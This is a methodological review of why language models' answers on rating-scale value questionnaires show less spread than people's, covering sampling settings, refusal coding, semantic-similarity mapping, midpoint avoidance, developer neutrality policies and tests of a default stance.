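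The study gives no sign that models generally favour the middle of a scale. On film reviews, where people had rated the texts themselves, the models used the middle third somewhat less often than people did. The models did place more of the news sentences in the middle third for political leaning, 44% to 67% depending on the scale, compared with 19% for the human labels. But those labels record whether the news outlet leans left, centre or right, so a neutral sentence from a left-leaning outlet counts as left. The prompt also instructed the models to use the midpoint when the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear. Even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have placed more sentences in the middle than the 19% labelled that way.

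Longer scales aren't always worse, either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10, with 0–100 in between. Each model scored moral choices consistently across scales but was much less consistent in open-ended judgments of writing quality. The consistency on moral choices is mildly reassuring for value statements, but average scores can agree even if the models' scores vary less than people's.

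Switching to yes/no questions can change a model's answers more than renumbering the scale. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini judged whether one business model was better than another, 20 times in each of three formats. The model almost always answered "no" when the choice was yes or no, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100. A researcher who had used only the five-point scale might have mistaken the answers for mild, settled agreement.

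Mixing scales can also make a model seem able to predict which questions divide people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared the variance of simulated and real answers question by question. Among the 12 questions that shared a 1–5 scale, the model's ranking of the questions by variance had almost no relation to the real one (a rank correlation of 0.03). The paper also divided each variance by the largest variance possible given that question's average answer, and the correlation over 21 questions was then 0.66. Because the two checks give different results, a study should report both the raw variances for a single format and the adjusted ones.

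### Temperature and other sampling settings

Suppose an assistant gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% and 10%, which have an SD of 0.97. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 lowers the SD to 0.74, and at temperature 0 every run produces a 4. Nucleus (top-p) sampling also reduces the spread, by dropping the least likely options once the likelier ones add up to a chosen share, often 90%. In this example, it removes the rating of 1 and lowers the SD to 0.78, even at temperature 1.

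The check is to set the temperature to 1, turn off nucleus sampling and keep the prompt unchanged. If the ratings spread out, the earlier settings had suppressed answers that the model gave meaningful probability. A spread that appears only at temperatures far above 1 isn't evidence of this, because a high enough temperature flattens any distribution. This test can't be run on some current models. Jo and colleagues note that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ignores custom temperatures and that OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when reasoning is on.

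Temperature 0 also changes the average. In the example, the model always answers 4, its most likely rating, while the mean is 3.6. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared sampling with temperature 0 on 143 World Values Survey questions, using four small open models. Sampling brought the average answers closer to the American averages for every model, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

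The number of runs also matters. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) administered the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political opinions, four times in each language at a temperature of 0.5. Four runs may be enough to estimate an average position, but they are even less suited to measuring spread than Kirgis's ten queries.

### Reading the probabilities instead of sampling

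Where token probabilities are available, a researcher can compare them with the sampled ratings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the probabilities of the option letters, rescaled to add up to 1. If the probabilities spread widely but ratings sampled with the same prompt bunch together, the sampling settings are the likely cause. If the probabilities bunch together too, changing those settings won't restore the missing answers unless it artificially flattens the probabilities.

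Rescaling can hide how rarely the model would have given a number. Suppose the five digits together have a probability of 2%, almost all of it on 4, and the other 98% goes to words that would begin a refusal or a qualified answer. After rescaling, the model appears almost certain of 4. A study should therefore report the total probability of the valid options before rescaling. For OpenAI's models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, so they had to estimate the others.

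### Refusals and evasive midpoints

A model may decline to rate a controversial statement, or give a balanced discussion without a number, and the way these responses are coded can change the measured spread. Suppose that out of 100 runs an assistant gives 30 fours, 20 fives and 10 twos, and refuses 40 times. Dropping the refusals leaves a mean of 4 and an SD of 1. Counting them as threes lowers the mean to 3.6 and the SD to 0.92, and makes the midpoint the most common rating, although the assistant never gave it.

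Dropping refusals can also affect how much the ratings vary. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* limited replies to five tokens and kept only those that clearly contained one of the four valid codes. This makes replies easy to score, but if a model tends to hedge on questions where its answers would otherwise be split, the remaining replies will look too uniform. Libovický tried to prevent refusals by leaving out questions about personal experience and making others more general, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". People can agree that family matters in human life while differing about its place in their own, so the rewording may itself narrow the answers. Testing this would require giving people the reworded questions too.

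A model may sometimes answer 3 as a way of refusing to give a view. To check for this, the researcher can run the prompt with and without a separate option such as "I prefer not to give a view", keeping everything else the same. If the model switches from 3 to the new option, the 3 was probably a way of avoiding the question. A 3 that the model still gives when it has the new option is better evidence of a middle position.

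### Letting the model answer in words

The most striking evidence that the answer format causes the narrowing comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy new personal care products. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of these people and showed the models the same products. When GPT-4o had to reply with a number from 1 to 5, it usually answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most of the people surveyed chose 4 or 5.

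Maier and colleagues then had the models answer briefly in words and used semantic similarity rating to place each answer on the scale.

1. The researcher writes a reference sentence for each scale point, from one that makes a purchase sound unlikely to one that makes it sound likely.
2. An embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, processes the reply and the five sentences.
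3. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity between the reply and each reference sentence. This measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is higher for texts with similar meanings.
4. The researcher subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then divides each by the new total. The results add up to 1 and serve as probabilities for the five ratings.
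5. The researcher repeats this with other sets of reference sentences (six in this study) and averages the results.

If s_r is the similarity to the sentence for rating r, step 4 gives

p_r = (s_r − s_min) / Σ_j (s_j − s_min)

The subtraction is necessary because sentences about buying a product resemble one another even when they express opposite intentions. Without it, all five ratings would get nearly the same probability.

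The method raised the similarity between the model's and people's rating distributions from 0.26 to 0.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.80 for Gemini. Maier and colleagues calculated similarity by comparing, at each scale point, the share of answers at or below it in the two groups. They subtracted the largest difference from 1, so identical distributions score 1. Temperature could not explain the poor direct ratings, since increasing it from 0.5 to 1.5 only raised GPT-4o's similarity from 0.26 to 0.29.

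These ratings are of whether to buy products such as a body wash, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on value statements. Maier and colleagues did try one other question, how relevant the product was to the respondent, and Gemini's distributions reached a similarity of 0.81. But rating a product's relevance is still very different from rating a statement about respect for authority. Both models are also old, and a current model might not answer 3 so often.

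### Recovered spread or added spread

The similarity score depends on how high the ratings are as well as how widely they vary. Suppose that 4% of people choose 1, 6% choose 2, 16% choose 3, 34% choose 4 and 40% choose 5, which gives a mean of 4.0, as in the real surveys. A model that always answers 3 has a similarity of 0.26 to these people, and one that always answers 4 has a similarity of 0.60, although neither model's ratings vary. More than half of a rise from 0.26 to 0.88 could therefore come from shifting every answer up one point. GPT-4o's average rating did rise, from 2.96 with direct rating to 3.77 with the similarity method.

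The mapping also adds variation that the answers don't have. Suppose an assistant answers the statement about authority with the same sentence in all 100 runs, and that sentence's similarities to the five reference sentences are 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.66. Subtracting the lowest, 0.60, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06. Dividing these by their total, 0.20, gives the five ratings probabilities of 0, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The SD of these ratings is 0.94, about three quarters of the invented human sample's 1.25, even though all 100 answers were identical.

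Maier and colleagues describe an optional parameter that changes the width of this distribution, which they left at 1. Like temperature, the parameter sharpens the probabilities when set below 1 and flattens them when set above 1. In the example, the same answer from the assistant would give an SD of 0.75 with the parameter at 0.5 and 1.04 with it at 2. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so it is unclear how well the sentences would work elsewhere.

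To separate the two sources of spread, a researcher can use the fact that

variance of mapped ratings = average variance within each answer + variance between the answers' averages

If the answers are identical, all of the variance (0.89 in the example) comes from within each answer. Only the variance between answers can reflect differences in what the model wrote, so a study that uses this method should report the two parts separately.

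In another of Maier and colleagues' conditions, the model that had written the reply also converted it into a single number, after seeing examples of which sentiments deserve which rating. This procedure can't spread one answer over several points, but GPT-4o's similarity still reached 0.72, so answering in words improved on direct rating even without the added spread. The further increase to 0.88 is harder to interpret.

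A test without personal details gives more reason for caution. When Maier and colleagues told Gemini nothing about the people it was playing, its rating distributions became even more similar to people's, with a similarity of 0.91, but it became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. They measured this ability by correlating the model's average ratings with people's across the 57 products, then dividing by the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents, which is about the highest correlation a model could reach. With personal details, Gemini reached 92% of the attainable correlation using the best set of reference sentences. Without them, it reached 50%, and only 15.5% when averaged over all six sets.

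A model's rating distributions can closely resemble people's even when it ranks the products poorly, because people's average ratings for the 57 products all lay close to 4.0. A model that produced the same typical distribution for every product would come close to the real one each time without distinguishing between the products. When Maier and colleagues tried to fix direct rating by changing the prompt to encourage higher ratings, the distributions improved a little but the ranking of products got worse. Huang and Lee found that, conversely, changes that improve the match with individuals can worsen the match with the overall distribution.

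### Error variance and a control with human answers

In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (February 2026), Vera Pichardo tested whether models rate text too uniformly when they convert it into numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers in five personal styles, with each answer meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the answers without being told the intended ratings, as did GPT-4o and a version of the similarity method that gives each answer a single whole number.

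The variance of the differences between assigned and intended ratings (the errors) was 0.21 for Claude, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the similarity method. Vera Pichardo calls this a fourfold compression and concludes that model raters are artificially precise. These figures don't measure the spread of the ratings themselves, so they don't show that the similarity method recovers spread that model raters lose. For example, if the intended ratings are divided equally among the five points, a rater who always answers 3 has no spread but an error variance of 2, which is larger than any of these figures.

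The other results suggest that most of the larger figure is error. Claude gave exactly the intended rating 73% of the time and was never more than one point off. The similarity method was exactly right 50% of the time and within one point 90% of the time, and it tended to pull ratings towards the middle. Claude's largest errors moved ratings away from the middle, often giving a 1 to answers meant as a 2. This experiment therefore gives no reason to think that having a model read text narrows the ratings. It remains possible that Claude and GPT-4o both associate a "4" with the same wording and that people don't.

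Answers written by people can settle that doubt, and Vera Pichardo ran part of this test. On 69 human-written answers to consumer questions, Claude matched the expected rating 87% of the time and the similarity method 65%. Switching to OpenAI's embedding model raised the similarity method's score to 77%. The similarity method was right on 75% of the items about agreement but only 33% of those about importance, and OpenAI's model did not improve the result for importance. These percentages are rough, because there were only eight or nine items of each kind. The low score on importance is still a concern for research on values, since surveys often ask how important something is. A single researcher set the expected ratings and considered about a fifth of them debatable.

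For a full control, the researcher would ask a few hundred people to rate value statements and explain each rating in a sentence or two. The researcher would then map their explanations to ratings with the same reference sentences and settings used for the model's, and compare the results with the ratings the people chose. The people who all chose 4 on a statement are especially useful because their chosen ratings have no spread. If their mapped ratings have a variance of 0.89 and the model's have a variance of 1.21, subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.32, an SD of 0.57, as an estimate of the spread in what the model said. That is about half the SD of the model's mapped ratings, 1.10, but still more than the 0.24 from direct rating in the authority example. The estimate is slightly too low if people who choose the same number hold somewhat different views, as they probably do.

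### The nearest test on value questions

Libovický's experiment comes closest to comparing answers in words with answers in numbers on questions about values. The models answered World Values Survey questions either with a number alone or with a written justification followed by a number. Libovický used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far the models' answers were from Americans' answers. Between countries, the divergence ranged from 0.07 for the United States and Britain to 0.44 for Germany and Iran.

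With sampling, writing a justification first reduced the distance from 0.77 to 0.26 for a Mistral model, from 2.99 to 1.47 for Llama 3 and from 1.27 to 1.13 for Qwen 2.5. It increased the distance from 0.72 to 0.97 for EuroLLM. The format therefore affects ratings of values too, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model. These distances can shrink because the favourite answer moved, because the answers spread out, or both, so they don't measure how much of the narrowing a justification removes.

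Libovický also examined how answers to different questions correlate, such as whether respondents who want more religion in public life also hold traditional views of motherhood. Treating each run as a respondent, Libovický compared the correlations in the models' answers with those in real people's. The Mistral model that justified its answers had come closest to the Americans on individual questions. But its correlations differed from the Americans' by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while no two countries differed by more than 0.95.

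## Testing whether the model holds moderate views

To test whether a model holds moderate views, a researcher has to check how far its ratings are from the midpoint. A small SD is not evidence of moderate views, because a model that always answers 5 has an SD of zero.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a rating x lies |x − 3| points from the midpoint. In the authority example this distance averages 1.03 for the people and 0.94 for the assistant. The assistant's ratings are almost as far out as the people's, although their SD is only a fifth as large. Squaring the distances shows where they come from. For ratings with mean m,

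average of (x − 3)² = variance + (m − 3)²

The mean squared distance from the midpoint is the variance of the ratings plus the squared distance between their mean and the midpoint. This is 1.55 + 0.02 for the people and 0.06 + 0.88 for the assistant. The people's ratings are far from the midpoint because people disagree with each other, while the assistant's are far from it because they lean one way. The means alone, 3.13 for the people and 3.94 for the assistant, make the people look more moderate, although only 24 of the 100 people chose the midpoint.

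### Four ways to arrive at the middle

Even ratings near the middle of the scale may not reflect moderate views. The model may hold a moderate view, for example that children should respect authority that has earned it. But it may instead be uncertain because it finds the arguments on both sides about equally good, or it may be declining to take sides. It may also tend to avoid the ends of the scale whatever the subject, and so give mild ratings even when its views are strong.

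Three changes to the questionnaire help to tell these apart:

| What lies behind the middling rating | A statement almost everyone accepts | Two extreme claims on opposite sides | The original statement without a midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle position | Strong agreement | Disagreement with both | A mild answer |
| Balanced uncertainty | Strong agreement | Ratings near the middle for both | Answers that change sides between runs |
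| Refusal to take sides | Strong agreement, since there are no sides to take | The midpoint for both | A refusal or a hedged reply |
| Habit of avoiding the ends | Mild agreement | Mild ratings, whatever the view | A mild answer |

Researchers can test whether a model avoids the ends of the scale by having it rate statements that nearly everybody in human data rates at the same end point, perhaps "It is wrong to torture an animal for fun". A model that gives this statement a 5 and contested statements a 3 does use the end of the scale. If it gives this statement a 4, some of its other 4s probably understate its view too.

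Opposing extreme claims test for moderate views better than a contested statement and its plain negation do, because a model that gives 3 to a contested statement should also give 3 to its negation under all four readings. A moderate rejects both "Children should obey every adult without asking why" and "Nobody should ever teach a child to obey", possibly rating each a 1, so a model that gives 3 to both is not showing moderation.

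Rejecting both claims doesn't prove that a model holds a moderate view either. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes". A model with that tendency would reject both extremes without holding any position between them. To guard against this, the test can include two more statements. The first is the plain negation of one of the claims, because a model that rejects both a statement and its negation is just answering "no". The second is a statement of the middle position, such as "Children should respect authority but learn when to question it", which a model with moderate views should agree with.

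### Avoiding an end of the scale on a factual question

A model's tendency to avoid the ends of a rating scale is easiest to recognise on questions that don't ask for opinions. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play 1,300 Korean adults. It answered 14 questions, one at a time, about whether the person could do various tasks on a computer or mobile device without help. The four options ran from "not at all" to "very much", with no midpoint. They matched the simulated adults to the population by age, education, region and sex, and compared their answers with those of 6,245 real adults from a national survey.

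The real adults chose "not at all" in 21.5% of their answers about computers and 13.7% of those about mobile devices. The simulated adults chose it in 0.18% and 0.30%, or 43 of 18,200 answers in total. Missing information could account for some of this difference, because a person's age and schooling don't determine whether they can use a computer. So Song and Hong added information about device access and use, taken from matching real respondents, to 400 of the descriptions.

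The added information stated that 25 of these simulated people had not used the Internet in the past month. For them, the model chose "not at all" on 17% of the computer questions and the next option up on 75%. The 374 real people who reported the same thing answered "not at all" 78% of the time. More than two thirds of them gave that answer to all seven questions, but none of the simulated people did.

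Moderate opinion can't explain this, since whether somebody can send a file is a matter of fact, and the model softened its answer even though it had the relevant information. It still used the top of the scale. About 11% of the simulated adults gave the highest rating to all seven computer questions, the same as among real adults, though they did so less often on the questions about mobile devices (4% against 11%). Neither reversing the order of the options nor removing an instruction not to stereotype made much difference to how often the model used the lowest option. The model apparently avoided that option because it means a person can't do something at all.

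Song and Hong also estimated how much of the shortfall comes from the simulated adults' apparent skill. They used a Rasch model, which places people's skill and the questions' difficulty on one scale. In the version they used, the probability P_s of choosing option s, compared with the option just below it, depends on

ln(P_s / P_(s−1)) = θ − δ_i − τ_s

where θ is the person's skill, δ_i is the difficulty of question i, and τ_s is an extra hurdle for reaching option s, the same for every question. Song and Hong fitted the difficulties and hurdles to the real adults' answers and kept them fixed. On this scale the simulated adults looked more skilled than the real ones and more alike. People with that mean and spread of skill should still have chosen "not at all" in about 1.8% of answers on computers and 3.9% on mobile devices. The simulated adults chose it roughly a tenth as often.

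Higher and more uniform skill seems to explain most of the missing answers, and avoidance of the lowest option seems to explain some of the rest. This split slightly understates the role of avoidance, because a model that never answers "not at all" will look more skilled as a result. Also, the result for people who don't use the Internet comes from an exploratory analysis of 25 simulated people and one model.

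A similar reluctance might keep a model from strongly disagreeing with a value statement, but the end of the scale it avoids may differ. The models that rated stereotypes in *StereoTales* used the lowest rating as often as people did and avoided the highest. When models score people's texts, they don't generally favour the middle. A study of value statements should therefore report separately how often the model uses each end of the scale.

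### Neutrality as a written policy

Models' refusal to take sides probably comes from their developers' rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, the company asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions, like most professionals who deal with the public. In *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, learntechmaury observes that the document mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values, beyond prohibiting conduct that almost everyone condemns. Anthropic has explained elsewhere that a model that favours certain views fails to respect users' independence or help them form their own judgments.

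OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version, organised around five values, in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports for a Taiwanese news site that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

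Neither company's rule, as described here, requires a model to answer 3 on questionnaires. A researcher who asks for a rating is asking for an opinion, so Anthropic's rule about unsolicited opinions doesn't obviously apply. It also isn't clear that a statement about children and respect is political. According to 林, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. Neutrality under these policies is a plausible explanation for a middling rating on abortion or immigration, but it is a weaker explanation for one on politeness and doesn't explain a 4 on cruelty.

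OpenAI's exception for explicit requests suggests a test. The researcher asks for a rating as usual, then asks again, adding that a one-sided answer is welcome and that the model should give the best-supported rating. If a 3 becomes a 5, the model may have had a preference that its neutral answer concealed. The added sentence could also push the model to pick a side at random, so the change is evidence of a preference only if the model picks the same side over many runs and several wordings of the request.

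### Uncertainty, and the reasons a model gives

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes MoralChoice, an early survey of models' moral choices. The survey gave 28 models short scenarios, each with two possible actions and no midpoint. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian rather than driving on. The other 680 were meant to be hard, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

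They asked each question in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the actions, and for the hard scenarios collected ten answers per form. This let them distinguish balanced uncertainty from sensitivity to the form of the question. An uncertain model might choose each action half the time in every form. Another model might always give the same answer within a form but choose one action in half the forms and the other action in the rest. Pooled over all the forms, both models' answers have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Within a single form, the uncertain model's answers still have an entropy of 1 bit, while the other model's have 0.

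In the clear scenarios, most models chose the sensible action. In the hard ones, most were uncertain, but seven had clear preferences, among them GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their average entropy was 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended to prefer the same actions. All four strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die, and continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime even though people would be killed. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models preferences that carried over to hard cases.

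A clear preference between two actions doesn't necessarily reflect a strong view. Someone who finds refusing very slightly better will refuse every time, so consistent choices are evidence against balanced uncertainty but are compatible with a mild opinion. The models tested are also long out of date, so the survey is now of interest mainly for its method.

That method shares a weakness with counting refusals as threes. If a model never gave a valid answer to some form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues gave each action a probability of 0.5, which could make the model look more undecided than its valid answers suggested. The problem was probably small here. When models accessed through their companies' servers declined a few of the scenarios, they answered once they were told not to use being a language model as an excuse.

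Asking a model to explain its ratings can separate moderate views from other causes of moderate ratings. The researcher has the model rate a statement and then explain the rating in two sentences. The rating comes first because writing a justification beforehand can change it, as Libovický's results show. The researcher removes the numbers, mixes in explanations from people who chose the same ratings, and gives them all to two coders who don't know who wrote each explanation or what result the researcher expects. The coders classify "Respect is good, but so is asking questions" as a middle position, "I can see both sides and can't decide" as uncertainty, and "It isn't my place to say" as a refusal. The researcher can detect a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale only after restoring the numbers, when an unqualified explanation such as "cruelty is always wrong" is matched with a 4.

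Agreement between the two coders tests only whether the categories are reliable. The model can write a sensible reason that played no part in its choice of number, so its reasons are most convincing when they are consistent with its ratings of the extreme claims and its ratings on the scale without a midpoint.

### Moral ratings more extreme than people's

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003, tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises this research, led by Matthew Grizzard, which compared the models' ratings of 60 situations involving moral, immoral or neutral behaviour with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated closely with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the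 60 situations.

The two models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one used nine and the other 16, while the human figures took 57 different values. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Grizzard's finding of extreme ratings alongside other research in which models gave far less varied answers than people when asked the same question repeatedly. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give the same severe rating every time.

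Both of Grizzard's comparisons set a model's scores against averages over many people, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose people rate an act on a scale from −4 ("extremely immoral") to +4 ("extremely moral"), like the one Dillion and colleagues use. If half of them rate it −4, 30% rate it −2 and 20% rate it 0, the average is −2.6. A model that answers −4 is more extreme than the average but gives the same rating as half of the people. Averages can also fall between the points of the scale, so they can take more distinct values than one person's ratings. To find out whether a model is more extreme than a person, the researcher has to compare its ratings with those of individual people.

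Severe ratings of clearly bad behaviour are good evidence against a general habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, as is Kirgis's finding that models are harsher than people about cruelty. But even a person with moderate opinions will condemn an obviously cruel act in the strongest terms, so these ratings are much weaker evidence about models' views on contested statements, where a moderate and a partisan would differ. The university also describes the models' ratings as predictions of people's judgments, so the models might give different ratings as their own.

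### Forcing the statements into an order

In a Q-sort, a respondent can't put everything in the middle. The respondent sorts a set of statements into columns, from lowest to highest priority, and each column holds a fixed number. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's theory of values and used nine columns, scored −4 to +4:

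| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements allowed | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

By design, every completed sort has a mean of 0 and an SD of 2.14. The spread between statements is therefore the same for people and models, and only the order of the statements can differ.

Thirty-five people, living in 22 countries, sorted the statements on screen. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families instead ranked all 140 statements from first to last, and a program then put the top eight in the +4 column, the next twelve in the +3 column, and so on. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, which gave 240 sorts.

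To summarise the people's answers, Zheng and colleagues correlated each person's sort with everyone else's and used factor analysis to look for groups who had sorted the statements similarly. They found three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (defined by 22 people's sorts), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Each viewpoint has its own typical arrangement of the 140 statements. Leaving out any one participant hardly changed these arrangements.

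Some models sorted the statements much more consistently than others. The average correlation between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 to 1.00 for two Qwen models, which produced identical sorts at both temperatures. A correlation of 1.00 doesn't necessarily show firm priorities, because a model that copied out the statements in the order of the prompt would also score 1.00, as long as that order stayed the same.

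The models' priorities rarely resembled any of the human viewpoints. For each model and temperature, Zheng and colleagues averaged the ten sorts, correlated the average with each of the three viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. The median of these correlations was 0.143 and the maximum was 0.332. Chance differences between runs can't be the main reason the correlations are so low, because even for GPT-5.1, the average of ten sorts should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of another ten, by the standard formula for combining repeated measurements.

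This result counts against one version of the moderation explanation, which holds that a model's values are a compromise among people's. An equal blend of three uncorrelated viewpoints would correlate with each of them at 1/√3, or about 0.58. The correlations would be higher if the viewpoints overlapped and lower if they opposed each other. None of the models came near 0.58. They may have priorities that these 35 people don't share, or ranking 140 statements at once may be too hard for them to produce a meaningful ranking.

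A test of the prompt's wording favours the second possibility, at least for GPT-5.1. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt and ran each version three times. If the versions had differed only by chance, their average sorts should have correlated at roughly 0.7. The correlations were 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. An order that changes this much when the prompt is reworded can hardly be the model's settled ranking of its values. A model might behave this way if it regarded most of the statements as about equally important, or if it had lost track of a long list.

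The models also explained their eight highest and eight lowest placements. Zheng and colleagues treated these explanations as after-the-fact accounts of the ranking and excluded them from the measurements.

Sorting statements into forced columns shows how a respondent ranks them, but not how strongly the respondent agrees with them. Someone who passionately agrees with all 140 statements and someone who barely cares about any of them could produce the same sort. To learn whether a model has real preferences among statements it rates near the middle, a researcher would also need the same model's free ratings of the same statements, which Zheng and colleagues did not collect. The researcher could then check where the statements the model rated 3 landed in the sort. If one of them reliably ended up several columns above another, under several wordings and with the list shuffled each time, the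 model would be distinguishing between statements it rates the same. If their order changed from one sort to the next, the identical ratings would accurately reflect the model's lack of preference among them.

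## Testing whether the model answers from one default stance

Under the default-stance explanation, an assistant's ratings vary little because they all come from one respondent. Its repeated ratings should therefore vary no more than one person's do on a retest. The assistant in the authority example easily passes this test, but so would a model that habitually chose the digit 4.

A respondent with settled answers should also give the same answers when the researcher rewords or translates the question. If the researcher tells the model to answer as a strict headmaster, its ratings of authority, obedience and school uniforms should shift together in ways that fit one person's outlook.

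Opposite statements allow a more exact check. Suppose the model's settled rating of a statement is v on a 1–5 scale, and a tendency to agree with anything adds a to every rating. Its ratings of the statement and of its negation are then

x = v + a and x′ = (6 − v) + a

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

a = (x + x′ − 6) / 2 and v = 3 + (x − x′) / 2

A model that rates the authority statement 4 and its negation 2 has a = 0 and v = 4, as a default stance predicts. A model that rates both 4 has a = 1 and v = 3, so it tends to agree, and its ratings show no opinion about authority. A negative value of a means a tendency to disagree. The calculation needs a true negation, and "Children should learn to question authority" isn't one, because a person can consistently agree with both it and the original statement.

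People who rate obedience highly tend to rate authority highly as well. If a model fills in a whole questionnaire in each run and draws on a different character each time, its ratings would also show this correlation across runs. Random variation in the two ratings would be uncorrelated if the model always answered as the same respondent. But a correlation alone wouldn't show that the model draws on different characters, because it could also be matching its later ratings to earlier ones still in its context.

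### Rewording and translation

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested how much rewording a question changes a model's answer. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how far a model's probabilities for supporting or opposing something moved between versions, on a scale where 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete reversal.

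Unusually, they also tested consistency within individual people. Eighty-one people answered paraphrases of the same question, and 84 answered related questions about one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal. The larger models were at least as consistent as the people on both tests. On related questions, the average inconsistency score was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3, a Meta model. Part of that advantage comes from the measure, because people's answers counted as a plain yes or no. A nearly undecided person who switches from yes to no counts as changing completely, while a model whose support falls from 55% to 45% counts as changing only slightly.

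The base version of Llama 3 had an even lower inconsistency score, 0.12, but this doesn't necessarily count against the idea that post-training creates the single respondent. A base model that gives 50% support to every version of a question would also be perfectly consistent on this measure, even though 100 runs would look like a divided population. Stability under rewording is evidence of one respondent only if the answers are also concentrated. The assistant's inconsistency also followed a more human pattern than the base model's. It was close to 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, and people were also consistent on the first topic and inconsistent on the second.

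Recent models answer consistently across paraphrases when the test is a choice between two options. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, with or without reasoning. With ten pairs, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points.

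*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a better-controlled test. The researchers took medical cases in which values conflict and reworded the phrases that expressed those values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. They ran each version ten times on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also repeated the original text to measure how often decisions change by chance. In other versions they reversed the values, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment. Decisions rarely changed under paraphrase but often changed under reversal, which suggests that the models responded to meaning and largely ignored wording. However, a model could change some of its decisions under reversal just by following the patient's wishes, without having firm values of its own.

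Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, each under 30 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question). The prompts combined neutral, friendly and combative tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini answered 10, the top of the scale, under every prompt. Their identical answers are a clear example of a default stance. Llama 3.1 8B refused the question under all 30 prompts, which is equally consistent but does not appear in the ratings.

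Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, changed its first answer to that question under 25 of the other 29 prompts. The SD across the prompts was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, or about 0.55 on a five-point scale (1.23 × 4/9). That is less than the 0.78 estimated for one person's retest on the authority statement. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and the human figure involves no rewording, but it suggests that a model can change its answer under most prompts and still vary no more than a single person.

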